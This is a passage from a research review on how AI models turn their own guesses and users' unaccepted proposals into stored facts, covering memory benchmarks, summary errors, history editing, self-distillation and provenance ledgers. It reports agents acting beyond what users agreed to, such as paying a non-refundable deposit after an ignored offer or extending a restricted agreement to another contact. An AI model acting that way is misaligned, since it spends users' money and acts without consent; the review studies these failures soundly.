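| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The best score was 0.23, slightly below what a coin toss would get, because the agents usually did the same thing in both cases. Some of the small scores are probably noise. An agent with no memory receives the same input in both cases, so Qwen's score of 0.10 without memory must come from random variation in its replies or in the scoring. Its score with the whole history was only slightly higher, at 0.14.

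These are all small, cheap models, and stronger ones might do better. When DeepSeek had the whole history, reasoning before acting raised its score only from 0.06 to 0.16. It did much better when the researchers gave it a list of the proposals that stated whether the user had accepted each one, scoring 0.43 without reasoning and 0.73 with it. So the model could use the distinction when it was stated explicitly, but rarely inferred it from the conversation.

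Agents also applied agreements too broadly. One user agreed to have video on "for calls with Leah only". Three of the four models, even when given the whole history, then set up a video call with the user's editor, Priya, without checking.

### When remembering more makes things worse

*False common ground* means acting on an assistant's proposal as if the user had accepted it, when the user had not. Chen and colleagues measure it as the share of ignored proposals that the agent carries out.

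Proposals that the user ignored still affected the agents' choices. When given the whole history, the four models were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the assistant had proposed it and the user had ignored it than if the assistant had never proposed it. The user had said nothing about it in either case, so the assistant's proposal caused the difference.

Adding the content of the proposals to existing memories increased false common ground. For Qwen with Mem0, it rose from 0.26 to 0.53. It fell to 0.29 when the researchers also added whether the user had accepted each proposal, so this information reversed most of the increase but did not improve on the original memories. The rise was smaller for Qwen with MemOS, from 0.34 to 0.46, and negligible for Gemini with MemOS, which already carried out 84% of ignored proposals.

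In one of these scenarios, the assistant had offered to book campsites automatically and the user had ignored the offer. Using MemOS's own notes, DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen all asked before paying a non-refundable $95 deposit. After the researchers added the assistant's offer to the notes, all three paid without asking. When the notes also recorded that the user hadn't accepted, DeepSeek and Qwen went back to asking, but Gemini still paid.

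A memory system that recalls more of a conversation would therefore score higher on an ordinary memory test but could still do more harm. MemOS scored 0.75 with Qwen on a standard test of keeping facts up to date, but only 0.11 on sensitivity.

### Where the information was lost

To locate the errors, the researchers checked whether someone could still work out the user's response from the stored notes, then from the retrieved ones. The table gives the share of each system's errors.

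| Memory | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Available, but the agent still got it wrong | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |

LangMem made most of its errors when writing to memory. In one case, the assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by their authors rather than by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and even that they had chosen one. All four models followed this supposed preference when they bought the next audiobook.

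A-Mem usually stored the user's response but failed to retrieve it. It searches for notes on the same topic as the new request, and a reply such as "yes, always do that" doesn't mention the topic. A question about grass stains is even less likely to turn up in a search about invitations.

These figures show where the information disappeared, which isn't necessarily what caused the error. An agent that ignores a user's response when it has the whole history would probably also ignore it in a better set of notes. Fixing how LangMem writes its notes might therefore only move many of its errors to the last stage.

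### Complete agents

Hermes and OpenJarvis, which have their own memory systems, had sensitivities between 0.06 and 0.21. With Qwen as the underlying model, turning on Hermes's memory made it 24 percentage points less likely to ask needlessly about a proposal the user had accepted, but also 14 points more likely to carry out one the user had ignored. For OpenJarvis, the changes were 12 and 11 points. Memory made both agents more likely to act in general, and only partly because they knew what the user had agreed to.

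The agents recorded ignored proposals as facts, and they also often dropped restrictions that users had placed on proposals. When OpenJarvis stored a proposal that a user had accepted with a restriction, it kept the restriction only 4% to 11% of the time. OpenJarvis extracts facts one turn at a time, which probably makes it easy to separate a proposal from the user's reply. Hermes could have searched the original conversations, but with Qwen it did so in only 20% of tests.

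Some of the failures were less serious because the agent openly stated its assumption when it acted, so a user could have objected. Giving credit for these cases raises Hermes's sensitivity with Qwen from 0.21 to 0.37.

Real users seldom accept or ignore a proposal as clearly as these invented users do. In a sample of WildChat conversations, Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals by the assistant about how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them and gave no response to 24%. In 41% of cases, they continued with the activity without agreeing to anything, for example by supplying a detail the assistant needed. Continuing may be permission to do something once, but it is weak evidence that the user agreed to an ongoing arrangement.

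### From proposals to guesses

The benchmark offers limited evidence about the tenant's lease because the lease terms are a matter of fact, not a proposal. A guess can be true even if the user ignores it, whereas an ignored proposal gives the agent no permission, however sensible it is. If 80% of an assistant's guesses about leases are right, a system that treats them all as facts will be wrong about 20% of them, whatever its rate of false common ground. A user can also make an arrangement binding by agreeing to it, but can't make a lease month-to-month by saying so.

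The errors that systems make when writing notes should carry over better to facts such as those about a user's lease. The note about audiobooks was a false claim about the user's taste, and the system produced it by recording the assistant's words as a fact about the user.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this more generally with 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, for example that the user lives in Seattle. In one history the claim came from the user, and in the other it came from a different source, such as the assistant or an outside report. Seven models then wrote memories from these histories using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

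When the claim came from another source, the models left it out 74% of the time, stored it as though the user had authorised it 17.8% of the time, and kept the source's limits clear only 8.2% of the time. About two-thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost those limits. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and the remaining combination stored none of these claims.

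In a separate test, the models received a note that didn't name its source and had to decide whether to use it in a later task. They used it in 50.3% of cases where they shouldn't have and 49.4% of cases where they should have, so they couldn't tell the two apart. When the note named its source, they still used it in 40.5% of cases where they shouldn't have.

These histories include reports about users and suggestions from assistants, but not an assistant's own guesses about a user's circumstances. I expect such guesses to lose their source at least as easily, because they usually start from something the user did say. For example, the note "rents month-to-month" could come from a tenant who only mentioned paying monthly.

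### Whether doubt survives a summary

There is less evidence on whether summaries drop words like "probably", and most direct tests come from one researcher using small sets of examples. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave memory systems ten hedged remarks that someone called Alice was an administrator. Mem0 and LangMem turned all ten into plain statements of fact, while a system that stored messages word for word turned none.

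Dropping a word like "probably" from a model's notes can change its decisions. Five models that controlled access to a computer system wrongly granted 81% of Alice's requests when their notes read "Alice's clearance is admin". When the notes read that she was "probably" an admin, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24% to 40%. Models may account for a written "probably" more easily than for a user's failure to respond, which leaves no words in the text.

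How often a hedge survives depends on how much the system has to cut. In a first attempt at another experiment, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) asked a model to compress a single short note, and the model dropped nothing. The main experiment used 60 claims and very tight limits, such as 25 words for eight notes. When the doubt was in brackets after the claim, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved it in 14% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 41%. Haiku stored the claim as plain fact in 22% of trials and omitted it entirely in 63%, which does not turn a guess into a fact.

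Results from larger studies of other kinds of text are mixed. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models broadened the conclusions, for instance by turning a result about the people in a trial into a statement about patients in general. Asking the models to be accurate tended to make them do this more. The Claude models did it least. All ten models are now old.

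*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) found that summaries of 74 Japanese medical videos used proportionally fewer tentative words and fewer words that express certainty, so compression did not simply make them sound more confident. But a model that judged the videos from the summaries mistook 32 of 64 misleading videos for sound ones, compared with one when it read the full transcripts.

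### Inferences that begin in the notes

A model can also add a guess of its own when it writes a summary. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) reviewed memories that a model had written from old business emails and judged 29 of them misleading. Two had lost a hedge or something similar, and the other 27 contained claims the model had invented or inferred. One memory stated that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, but the sender had only asked them both whether logistics could produce a report, so the email had no hedge to preserve. Among 20 misleading memories written from invented gossip, 11 had lost a hedge or similar information, so the main problem depends on the source material. Kwon was the only person who labelled the emails, and a second pass matched the first labels only 70% of the time.

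*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) found similar additions in the summaries that agents use to continue long tasks. Of 26,881 entries, up to 17.9% had no basis in the agent's tool results or the previous summary. The figure was 67.7% for entries about work still to do. Entries that accurately repeated the user's instructions also counted as having no basis, so 67.7% is not an error rate.

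Some summaries changed the task. In one case, a user asked an agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request", and the summary turned this into an instruction to send the list. The agent then sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that followed a specific entry in the summary. They don't give the same figure for successful runs, in which agents presumably followed their summaries too, so the figure shows how the failures happened but not how often following a summary leads to failure.

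Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and plans reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary contained about four unsupported items because the model kept making new ones. Correcting one summary would therefore not keep them out of later summaries.

### Facts that go out of date

A note can also become false after the system writes it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user says something that makes an earlier fact out of date without mentioning that fact. In some, both statements are about the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one thing affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

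Each scenario has three tests. The table gives the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models, with the cycling scenario as an example.

| Test | Example | Same thing changed | Something related changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Question that assumes the old fact | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
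| Ordinary request | Can you suggest how to commute this week? | 71% | 55% |

Its overall score was 55.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%, and newer models may do better than either. The low scores in the middle row resemble accommodation, since a model that can identify the old fact as outdated will often still accept a question's assumption that it holds.

Five existing memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5.1% and 17.8%, while GPT-4o-mini without one scored 8.7%. LightMem scored highest. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact but still got 99% of those wrong, so retrieval wasn't its main difficulty. Part of the problem arose when it wrote its notes. The old fact was often among the notes it compared with the new evidence, but it marked only 3.3% of these old notes as needing an update.

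In these scenarios, the user supplied the old fact and it was once true, whereas the guess about the lease was never true. But a system that has stored both as plain facts can't distinguish them. If the tenant later mentions having signed until June, the system would have to detect the conflict with its stored guess, just as it would with an outdated fact.

Updating too readily would cause the opposite problem. In another example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to realise that they no longer live there. But the user could be on holiday, and a system that changed their home city on that evidence would be storing another unconfirmed inference.

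## Trials that change the conversation history or retrain the model

If a model's earlier replies cause its later mistakes, removing those replies should prevent some of the mistakes. Researchers can test this by shortening, removing or replacing the model's replies in the transcript before they send it to the model, while keeping the user's words the same. If the answers then change consistently, the edit must be the cause.

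Let $u_{1:n}$ be the user's messages, $a_{1:n-1}$ the model's earlier replies, $a'_{1:n-1}$ the edited replies and $S$ the score of the next answer. The effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[S \mid u_{1:n}, a'_{1:n-1}] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid u_{1:n}, a_{1:n-1}].$$

The formula uses averages because a model can answer the same transcript differently each time, so one better answer after an edit could be luck.

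This is stronger evidence than the link between early answers and low scores in sharded conversations, because harder problems might have caused both. But an edit can remove several things at once. For example, deleting the assistant's first reply to the tenant would remove the guess about the lease, the word "probably" and six paragraphs of advice, some of it useful.

### Real chats with shorter histories

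Huang and colleagues edited the histories of 350 real conversations, 200 from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM, each with five to ten exchanges. Four models (Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answered the user's messages with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then compared each reduced-history answer with the full-history answer and chose which was higher in quality and which stayed on topic better. One of the researchers checked 80 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on more than 92% for each criterion.

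The table shows how many of the four models did about as well as they did with the full history, or better. The researchers treated small gaps in win rates as negligible.

| What the model received with the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
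| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Models often didn't need the old replies because 36.4% of the later messages were new requests that made sense on their own, such as a question about how to call one function inside another in Python. Summaries also kept answers focused. In one chat, a user asked whether a training method would slow a neural network down when the network was far from the right solution. With the full history, the model mostly answered the user's previous question again, but with summaries it answered the new one.

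The old replies in these runs came from the original chats, so a different model from the one being tested had usually written them. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, removing them improved results for GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, but GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers with the replies left in.

Shortening the history might not remove the guess about the tenant's lease. If the tenant asked for the letter right after the answer about the deposit, the previous exchange would include "since you are on a month-to-month lease" but not the earlier "probably".

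### Errors that carry over

In the clustering example, the model copied the Jaccard distance (a measure based on how much two sets overlap) from its UMAP code into a new t-SNE program. The user's request was the same with and without the old reply, so the bug probably came from the old code, although one pair of answers isn't enough to rule out chance.

Something similar happened when a user asked for a function to split a piece of text. Given the full history, the model reused most of a table-processing function from its first reply and never wrote the function the user wanted. It wrote that function when given summaries of its earlier replies instead.

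To estimate how common context pollution is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 conversations. In 39 of the flagged replies, GPT-5.2 had followed an assumption, storyline or task from an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. This category is the closest to the tenant's problem, but it also includes cases that don't involve a guess about the user. Another 30 flagged replies involved code, and 27 involved false facts.

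In these 96 cases, the researchers then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude no longer flagged any of the answers, so a long input alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. This result is not very surprising, because a model can't repeat an invented fact that is no longer in its input. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

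After reading the unrelated text, GPT-5.2 once wrote an apology saying "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", apparently because the assistant label led it to treat the text as its own. But in tests by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B usually rejected a planted answer under the same label when it was obviously wrong. A doubtful guess about a lease would be harder to reject. Larger models may do no better, since Huang and colleagues cite a finding by Sinha and others that overreliance on earlier replies doesn't seem to decrease with model size.

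### When a model needs its earlier replies

Removing old replies did the most harm when the user's next message referred to them. One user had asked for citations and then wrote "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, the model has no record of which citation to replace. On follow-up messages, the answers GPT-5.2 generated without the old replies won about 30% of comparisons, and Qwen3-4B's won about 40%.

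Confirmations also depend on the assistant's earlier replies. If the assistant asks whether the lease is month-to-month and the tenant answers "yes", deleting the question makes the answer meaningless. Removing every assistant reply would therefore erase facts the user had confirmed as well as guesses.

A system could instead decide at each turn whether to keep the old replies. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this for GPT-5.2. It kept over 99% of the performance of the full history but still used 87% of the text. It was also poor at predicting when the full history would produce the better answer. Because it kept either all the old replies or none, it couldn't remove a guess and keep the advice around it.

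### Removing replies from sharded maths problems

Real chats seldom have a single right answer, so Huang and colleagues also used the 103 sharded maths problems from Laban and colleagues' experiment. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with placeholders, accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations that improved, the model had originally invented a detail and kept using it, or had concluded through faulty reasoning that the problem was impossible. This is direct evidence that a model's own early guesses can cause wrong final answers.

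It's less clear how much of the drop in sharded conversations these guesses explain. Li and colleagues found only a small average gain when they replaced replies with "Acknowledged". However, the placeholders came with an instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message, which may have lowered scores. In a sharded problem, that message may contain just one fact, such as how fast the snowballs melt, while the question is in the first message.

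### Reminders, warnings and fresh starts

Some remedies add text to the conversation. Laban and colleagues tried a final recap, in which the user says that the earlier answers were wrong, lists all the requirements and asks the model to try again. They also tried repeated reminders, in which each user message restates everything the user has said so far. GPT-4o-mini's average score on the Code, Database, Actions and Math tasks rose from 50.4 to 61.8 with reminders and to 66.5 with a recap.

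But when GPT-4o-mini received the same list of requirements in a single message, with no earlier conversation, it averaged 84.4. So earlier answers still seem to make later ones worse, even after the user has rejected them and restated every requirement. A recap is also hard to automate, since a real system would have to detect when the user has finished giving requirements and whether its earlier answers were wrong.

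Warning GPT-4o that the user might leave things out raised its average by only about one point, and lowering the temperature didn't make sharded conversations reliable. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) tested stricter instructions on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Telling the models to wait until the user had stated every value needed raised Phi-4's score on sharded maths from 61.2% to 67.9% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 44.7% to 31.3%. All five models did worse when GPT-4o-mini decided at each turn whether they had enough information to answer. When Llama 3.1 8B made this decision for itself, its score fell to 4.4%, presumably because it rarely decided that it had enough.

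Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation and put all their requirements in one message, since models did nearly as well when given all the shards together as when given the original instruction. Users can also ask the model to write that message, but this could make a guess harder to spot. If the assistant writes "I rent month to month and my landlord wants me out", and the tenant pastes this into a new chat, the guess appears as the user's own statement. Starting a new chat also doesn't remove a guess from persistent memory.

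### Rewriting the request

Liu and colleagues developed a Mediator that automatically combines the requirements into one complete request, which the assistant answers instead of the conversation. Another model writes a short list of rules to guide the Mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, and five examples per task were enough.

On the same four tasks, the Mediator raised average scores by 20.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 24.1 for GPT-5.2 and 21.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. It closed roughly 60% of the gap between sharded conversations and single messages. It helped most on Actions, where each model gained at least 40 points.

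*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) kept the conversation but attached a score to each of the user's earlier messages for its relevance to the task. The table compares the remedies on GPT-4o-mini, but only roughly, because the experiments were set up differently and *SeDT* left out the Database task.

| Remedy | Sharded conversation | With remedy | Whole task in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
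| Summary of the conversation | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| Repeated reminders | 50.4 | 61.8 | 86.9 |
| Final recap | 50.4 | 66.5 | 86.9 |
| Relevance scores (SeDT) | 53.3 | 68.7 | 86.0 |
| Mediator | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |

SeDT also labels the user's messages "confirmed" or "uncertain", based on their relevance rather than on what the user has agreed to. A message is labelled "uncertain" if its relevance score is below average, and in one maths problem the user's actual question got this label. The scores may not explain all of SeDT's improvement. On 25 maths problems, GPT-4o-mini averaged 68.0% with the real scores and 60.8% with random ones, and each of the three components of the real score did worse than random numbers when used alone.

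One of the Mediator's rules tells it to collect facts only from the user and to ignore the assistant's replies. Some of its gain on this benchmark may therefore come from removing the assistant's guesses, as in the trials by Huang and colleagues. The rule would keep the lease type out of the tenant's request, but it could also lose a fact that the tenant had confirmed only by saying "yes".

Another rule is that users aren't satisfied with an answer unless they explicitly approve it. This is sensible in a simulation where the conversation stops as soon as the model gets the right answer. But real users often move on because they are happy with the answer, so a Mediator that applied this rule to them would misread many conversations. The Mediator also writes in the first person, as the user, so if it included a guess, the assistant couldn't distinguish it from something the user had said.

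### Training a model to match its own better answers

Models often do well when they get a whole task in one message, so developers can use their answers to such messages to train them for longer conversations. In *self-distillation*, one copy of a model, the teacher, gets an easier version of the input than another copy, the student. Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's.

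Chen and colleagues, who built Intent-Eval, also developed Intent-OPSD. It gives the student the full conversation and the teacher a single message containing the task as it stands after the user's last decision. In the problem about Jairus and Jenny, the teacher's message would contain only Jairus's original rate of $0.80, while the student's conversation would also include the user suggesting $0.90 and then rejecting it. If the user had accepted the change, the teacher's message would contain only the $0.90 rate.

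The student writes an answer, and at each point both copies assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the student's probabilities at position $t$ are $p^S_t$ and the teacher's are $p^T_t$, the loss for an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p^S_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p^T_t \,\|\, m_t)\right], \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p^S_t + p^T_t).$$

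$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the student is about to write Jairus's rate and gives 40% to $0.80 and 60% to $0.90, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. If each rate is a single token, the loss at that point is about 0.15. It would be zero if their probabilities matched. Training changes only the student, and the loss is computed only on its final answer.

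Across four models and four tasks, Intent-OPSD raised average accuracy by 10.81 points, from 40.31% to 51.12%. Actions gained about 21 points and Code about 2. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, reached 47.39%. The advantage over fine-tuning depended on what the user did:

| What the user did | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed the task over several turns | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
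| Also asked two neutral questions about a detail | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Also proposed a change and accepted it | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
| Also proposed a change and rejected it | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |

Intent-OPSD did no better than fine-tuning after a rejected proposal, the closest of these cases to a guess that the model should drop. On maths, Qwen3-8B's score here fell from 38% to 23%. However, the rejected detail came from the user, so this doesn't directly test whether a model can drop its own guesses.

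### Training a model to wait

Found in Conversation, the method from Chen and colleagues at Stanford, is also meant to prevent the model from guessing. In the first stage, the model learns from example conversations to wait or ask for missing details until the user has revealed everything, and then to answer. The second stage is self-distillation, in which the student goes through the conversation using its own earlier replies, while the teacher sees all the shards in one message. As in Intent-OPSD, the student is trained only on the final answer, but here the teacher writes that answer and the student learns to give it probabilities similar to the teacher's.

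The table shows accuracy on sharded maths problems. The last column is the gain across turns divided by the original gap between the two ways of presenting the task. For example, Qwen2.5 7B recovered 19.8 of the 26.1 points it had been losing, or 76%.

| Model | Across turns, before | Across turns, after | One message, before | One message, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 52.6% | 100% |
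| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 72.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9% | 78.7% | 85.0% | 82.6% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 77.8% | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 88.0% | 75% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, lost 7.6 points when it got all the shards in one message. It may have had too little capacity to learn the new behaviour without losing some of the old. Some of the loss could be due to chance, since there were only 103 test problems. A developer would still have to check for a similar loss before using the method on a small model.

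The trained models also used up to 33% less text per conversation, because they no longer wrote long answers based on invented details. Their tendency to wait seems to have carried over to other tasks. After some extra training on final answers only, the five models scored between 51% and 82% on sharded Database tasks, compared with 25% to 40% before. This supports the idea that early queries partly explain why Database scores stay so low, but it doesn't prove it, because the extra training also taught the models what kind of final answer the test requires.

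These five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The results show that training can largely close the gap on this test, but a model that behaves differently might improve less.

### Dropping a guess or rebuilding the request

A model could do well on these tests by learning to drop its bad guesses, or by learning to combine the requirements from the user's messages at the end and solve the task afresh. Both methods would produce the same final answer, because by then the user has revealed every requirement. In the self-distillation stages, training rewards only that answer, so the model gets no credit for admitting that it guessed earlier or explaining what it has changed.

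Training Llama 3.1 8B only to wait before answering raised its score from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding self-distillation raised the score to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7% when the model wrote them itself. Practice with its own replies clearly helped, but those replies contained fewer guesses by then because the model had already learned to wait. The waiting stage also tended to make models wait too long, so part of the later gain probably came from learning when to answer.

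Intent-OPSD might do more to teach a model to overcome its guesses, since it doesn't train the earlier replies and the model has to answer correctly whatever they contain. But the same training could teach the model to ignore all its earlier replies. That would be harmless on a sharded task, where every requirement comes from the user, but a mistake when the user says "yes" or refers to "the second one".

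The Stanford team tested one kind of correction in 200 conversations about 20 maths problems, in which the user first gave false numbers and later corrected them. The trained Llama 3.1 8B got 69.5% right, compared with 71.0% when the user gave the right numbers from the start. This is encouraging, but the user supplied the false numbers and clearly said they were wrong, so the model didn't have to notice a mistake of its own.

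Researchers could separate the two abilities by permanently withholding one shard and inserting a guess about it into one of the model's earlier replies. The model couldn't recover the full request, but it could still ask about the missing fact or say that it was making an assumption. Comparing its answers with and without the inserted guess would show whether it was treating the guess as fact.

The tenant's conversation is like this, because the length of the lease never comes up. Rebuilding the request from the tenant's own messages would remove the unsupported claim about a month-to-month lease, but the model could easily make the same guess again when it wrote the letter. A model that had learned to wait might ask about the lease first. But its training wouldn't have prepared it for a tenant who ignored the question and asked for the letter again, because in its training conversations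 the missing facts always arrived by the last message.

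## Methods for recording who supplied each premise

Training can make a model less likely to guess, but it leaves no record of the guesses the model still makes. The *provenance* of a premise is the record of who supplied it and what evidence supports it. An assistant that kept this record could check the lease type before writing the tenant's letter. It could also work out which sentences to change if the tenant later mentioned a fixed term.

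### Truth maintenance

Computer scientists have built records like this since the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that stores the reasons for each belief, so that when a hypothesis is withdrawn, it can also update the beliefs that depended on it. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) explains that this was a separate module that maintained beliefs for other problem-solving programs.

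A *justification* in such a system lists the beliefs that must be present, $I$, the beliefs that must be absent, $O$, and the conclusion they support, $c$:

$$\langle I \mid O \rightarrow c \rangle.$$

California's legal presumption about leases fits this form. $I$ contains "the tenant pays rent monthly", $O$ contains "the lease has a fixed term", and $c$ is "the tenancy is month-to-month". If the tenant mentions a fixed term, the justification fails, and the program drops the conclusion and anything else left without a justification. It keeps any conclusion that has a second, independent justification. Park and colleagues withdrew one of two reasons for an answer and found that language models often get this case wrong.

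But a truth maintenance system only makes a guess easier to undo, not more likely to be right, because $O$ covers only what the program has on record. Until the tenant mentions the lease's term, the system would treat the lease as month-to-month, just as the assistant did.

A program that records its reasons can also trace a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and revise one of them, instead of undoing its latest choice. If a traveller rejects a flight, for example, the assistant could look for a misreading only among the assumptions it used to choose that flight.

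In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version of the truth maintenance system that labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. This lets a program keep several possibilities open. For example, a program helping a tenant could prepare one letter for a month-to-month tenancy and another for a fixed term, then use whichever matched the tenant's answer.

### Confirmation in spoken dialogue systems

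Telephone systems that booked travel or gave bus times had a different problem, which was that they often misheard callers. Some of them therefore kept a probability for each thing the caller might want. If $b(s)$ is the current probability that the caller wants $s$, and $o$ is what the system hears next, then as long as the caller's goal stays the same,

$$b'(s) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\,b(s')}.$$

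Suppose the system assigns a 60% probability to the caller having said "Austin" and 40% to "Boston". It outputs the question "Did you say Austin?" and classifies the reply as "yes". If it correctly recognises "yes" 90% of the time and mistakes "no" for "yes" 10% of the time, the probability of "Austin" rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 93%.

That question is an *explicit confirmation*. Designers also used *implicit confirmation*, such as "What day do you want to leave Austin?", which saves a turn but relies on the caller to object if Austin is wrong. A system could ask outright only about doubtful items and confirm the rest implicitly. "Since you are on a month-to-month lease" looks like an implicit confirmation, but the tenant's assistant had not recorded any doubtful item for the tenant's reply to confirm or reject.

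These systems could keep probabilities because they had a short list of things to find out, such as the city, date and time. Nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might assume, so the newer methods mostly record categories such as "pending" or "abandoned" instead.

### A ledger for the tenant's letter

Here is what a record of the tenant's conversation might look like just after the assistant writes the letter.

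| No. | Premise | Source | Status | Evidence | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The landlord wants the tenant out by the end of the month | User | Stated | First message | Opening of the letter |
| 2 | With monthly rent and no specified term, the law presumes a month-to-month tenancy | Document | Stated | State guide for tenants | 3 |
| 3 | The tenancy is month-to-month | Model | Inferred | 2, and no mention of a term | 4, stored note |
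| 4 | The landlord can end the tenancy by giving proper notice | Model | Inferred | 3, and the state guide | Request for notice, offer to leave |
| 5 | The tenant is willing to leave | Model | Inferred | Question about the deposit | Offer to leave |

If the tenant writes "I signed until next June", the assistant adds a sixth entry, with the user as its source and "stated" as its status. The new entry contradicts entry 3, which becomes "rejected". Entry 4 depended on entry 3, so it loses its support. The assistant has to remove the request for notice and the offer to leave, and correct the stored note. The opening of the letter can stay, and so can the earlier answer about the deposit, apart from the words "since you are on a month-to-month lease".

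The ledger shows what to remove but not what to write instead. The new letter should say that the lease runs until June and that the landlord can't end it sooner unless the tenant breaches it.

Entry 5 should not survive, but it does because nothing links it to entry 3. The tenant may have asked about the deposit only because they thought they had to leave. This dependency is easy to miss, and a ledger can track only the dependencies recorded in it.

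If the assistant had asked about the lease and the tenant had answered "yes", entry 3 would have the status "accepted", with the question and answer together as evidence. Deleting the assistant's old replies would have lost that confirmation.

### Requiring a quotation for every fact

MEMIR, a memory system from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, takes its main idea from psychologists' work on source monitoring. It divides a conversation into pages and then into *spans*, which preserve the exact words. A language model picks out names, times and events to help with searching. It then writes *claims*, each of which must cite between one and three spans. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all spans and $\text{sup}(x)$ is the set that supports a claim $x$, the rule is

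$$\emptyset \neq \text{sup}(x) \subseteq \mathcal{S}.$$

A search can find a name, a date or a quotation, but these can reach the answer only through a claim attached to them. The model that writes the answer receives the claims with their supporting quotations and is told to report insufficient evidence if they don't settle the question.

On LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, MEMIR scored 89.5 with GPT-4.1-mini on questions that need one fact, compared with 87.4 for the best of the other memory systems. On questions that combine several facts, it scored 70.2, compared with 74.8 for the best other system. On BEAM-100K, a harder benchmark, MEMIR averaged 48.3 and the best other system averaged 40.7.

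These tests measure general accuracy, and none of them checks whether an assistant's guess is later treated as a fact about the user. The closest is BEAM's category for questions that the conversation doesn't answer. MEMIR scored 37.5 there and its best rival scored 25.0, a difference of about five of the category's 40 questions.

MEMIR's rule would keep out a lease type that appeared nowhere in the conversation, but a claim could cite the assistant's guess, which appeared in the fourth paragraph of its first reply. The instructions for writing claims increase the risk because they tell the model to write the underlying fact and avoid claims that someone "said" or "asked" something. "The assistant said the tenancy was probably month-to-month" could therefore become "The tenant is on a month-to-month lease", with a genuine quotation attached. The answering model would still receive the quotation,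 including the word "probably", and might detect the difference.

### Checking for agreement before acting

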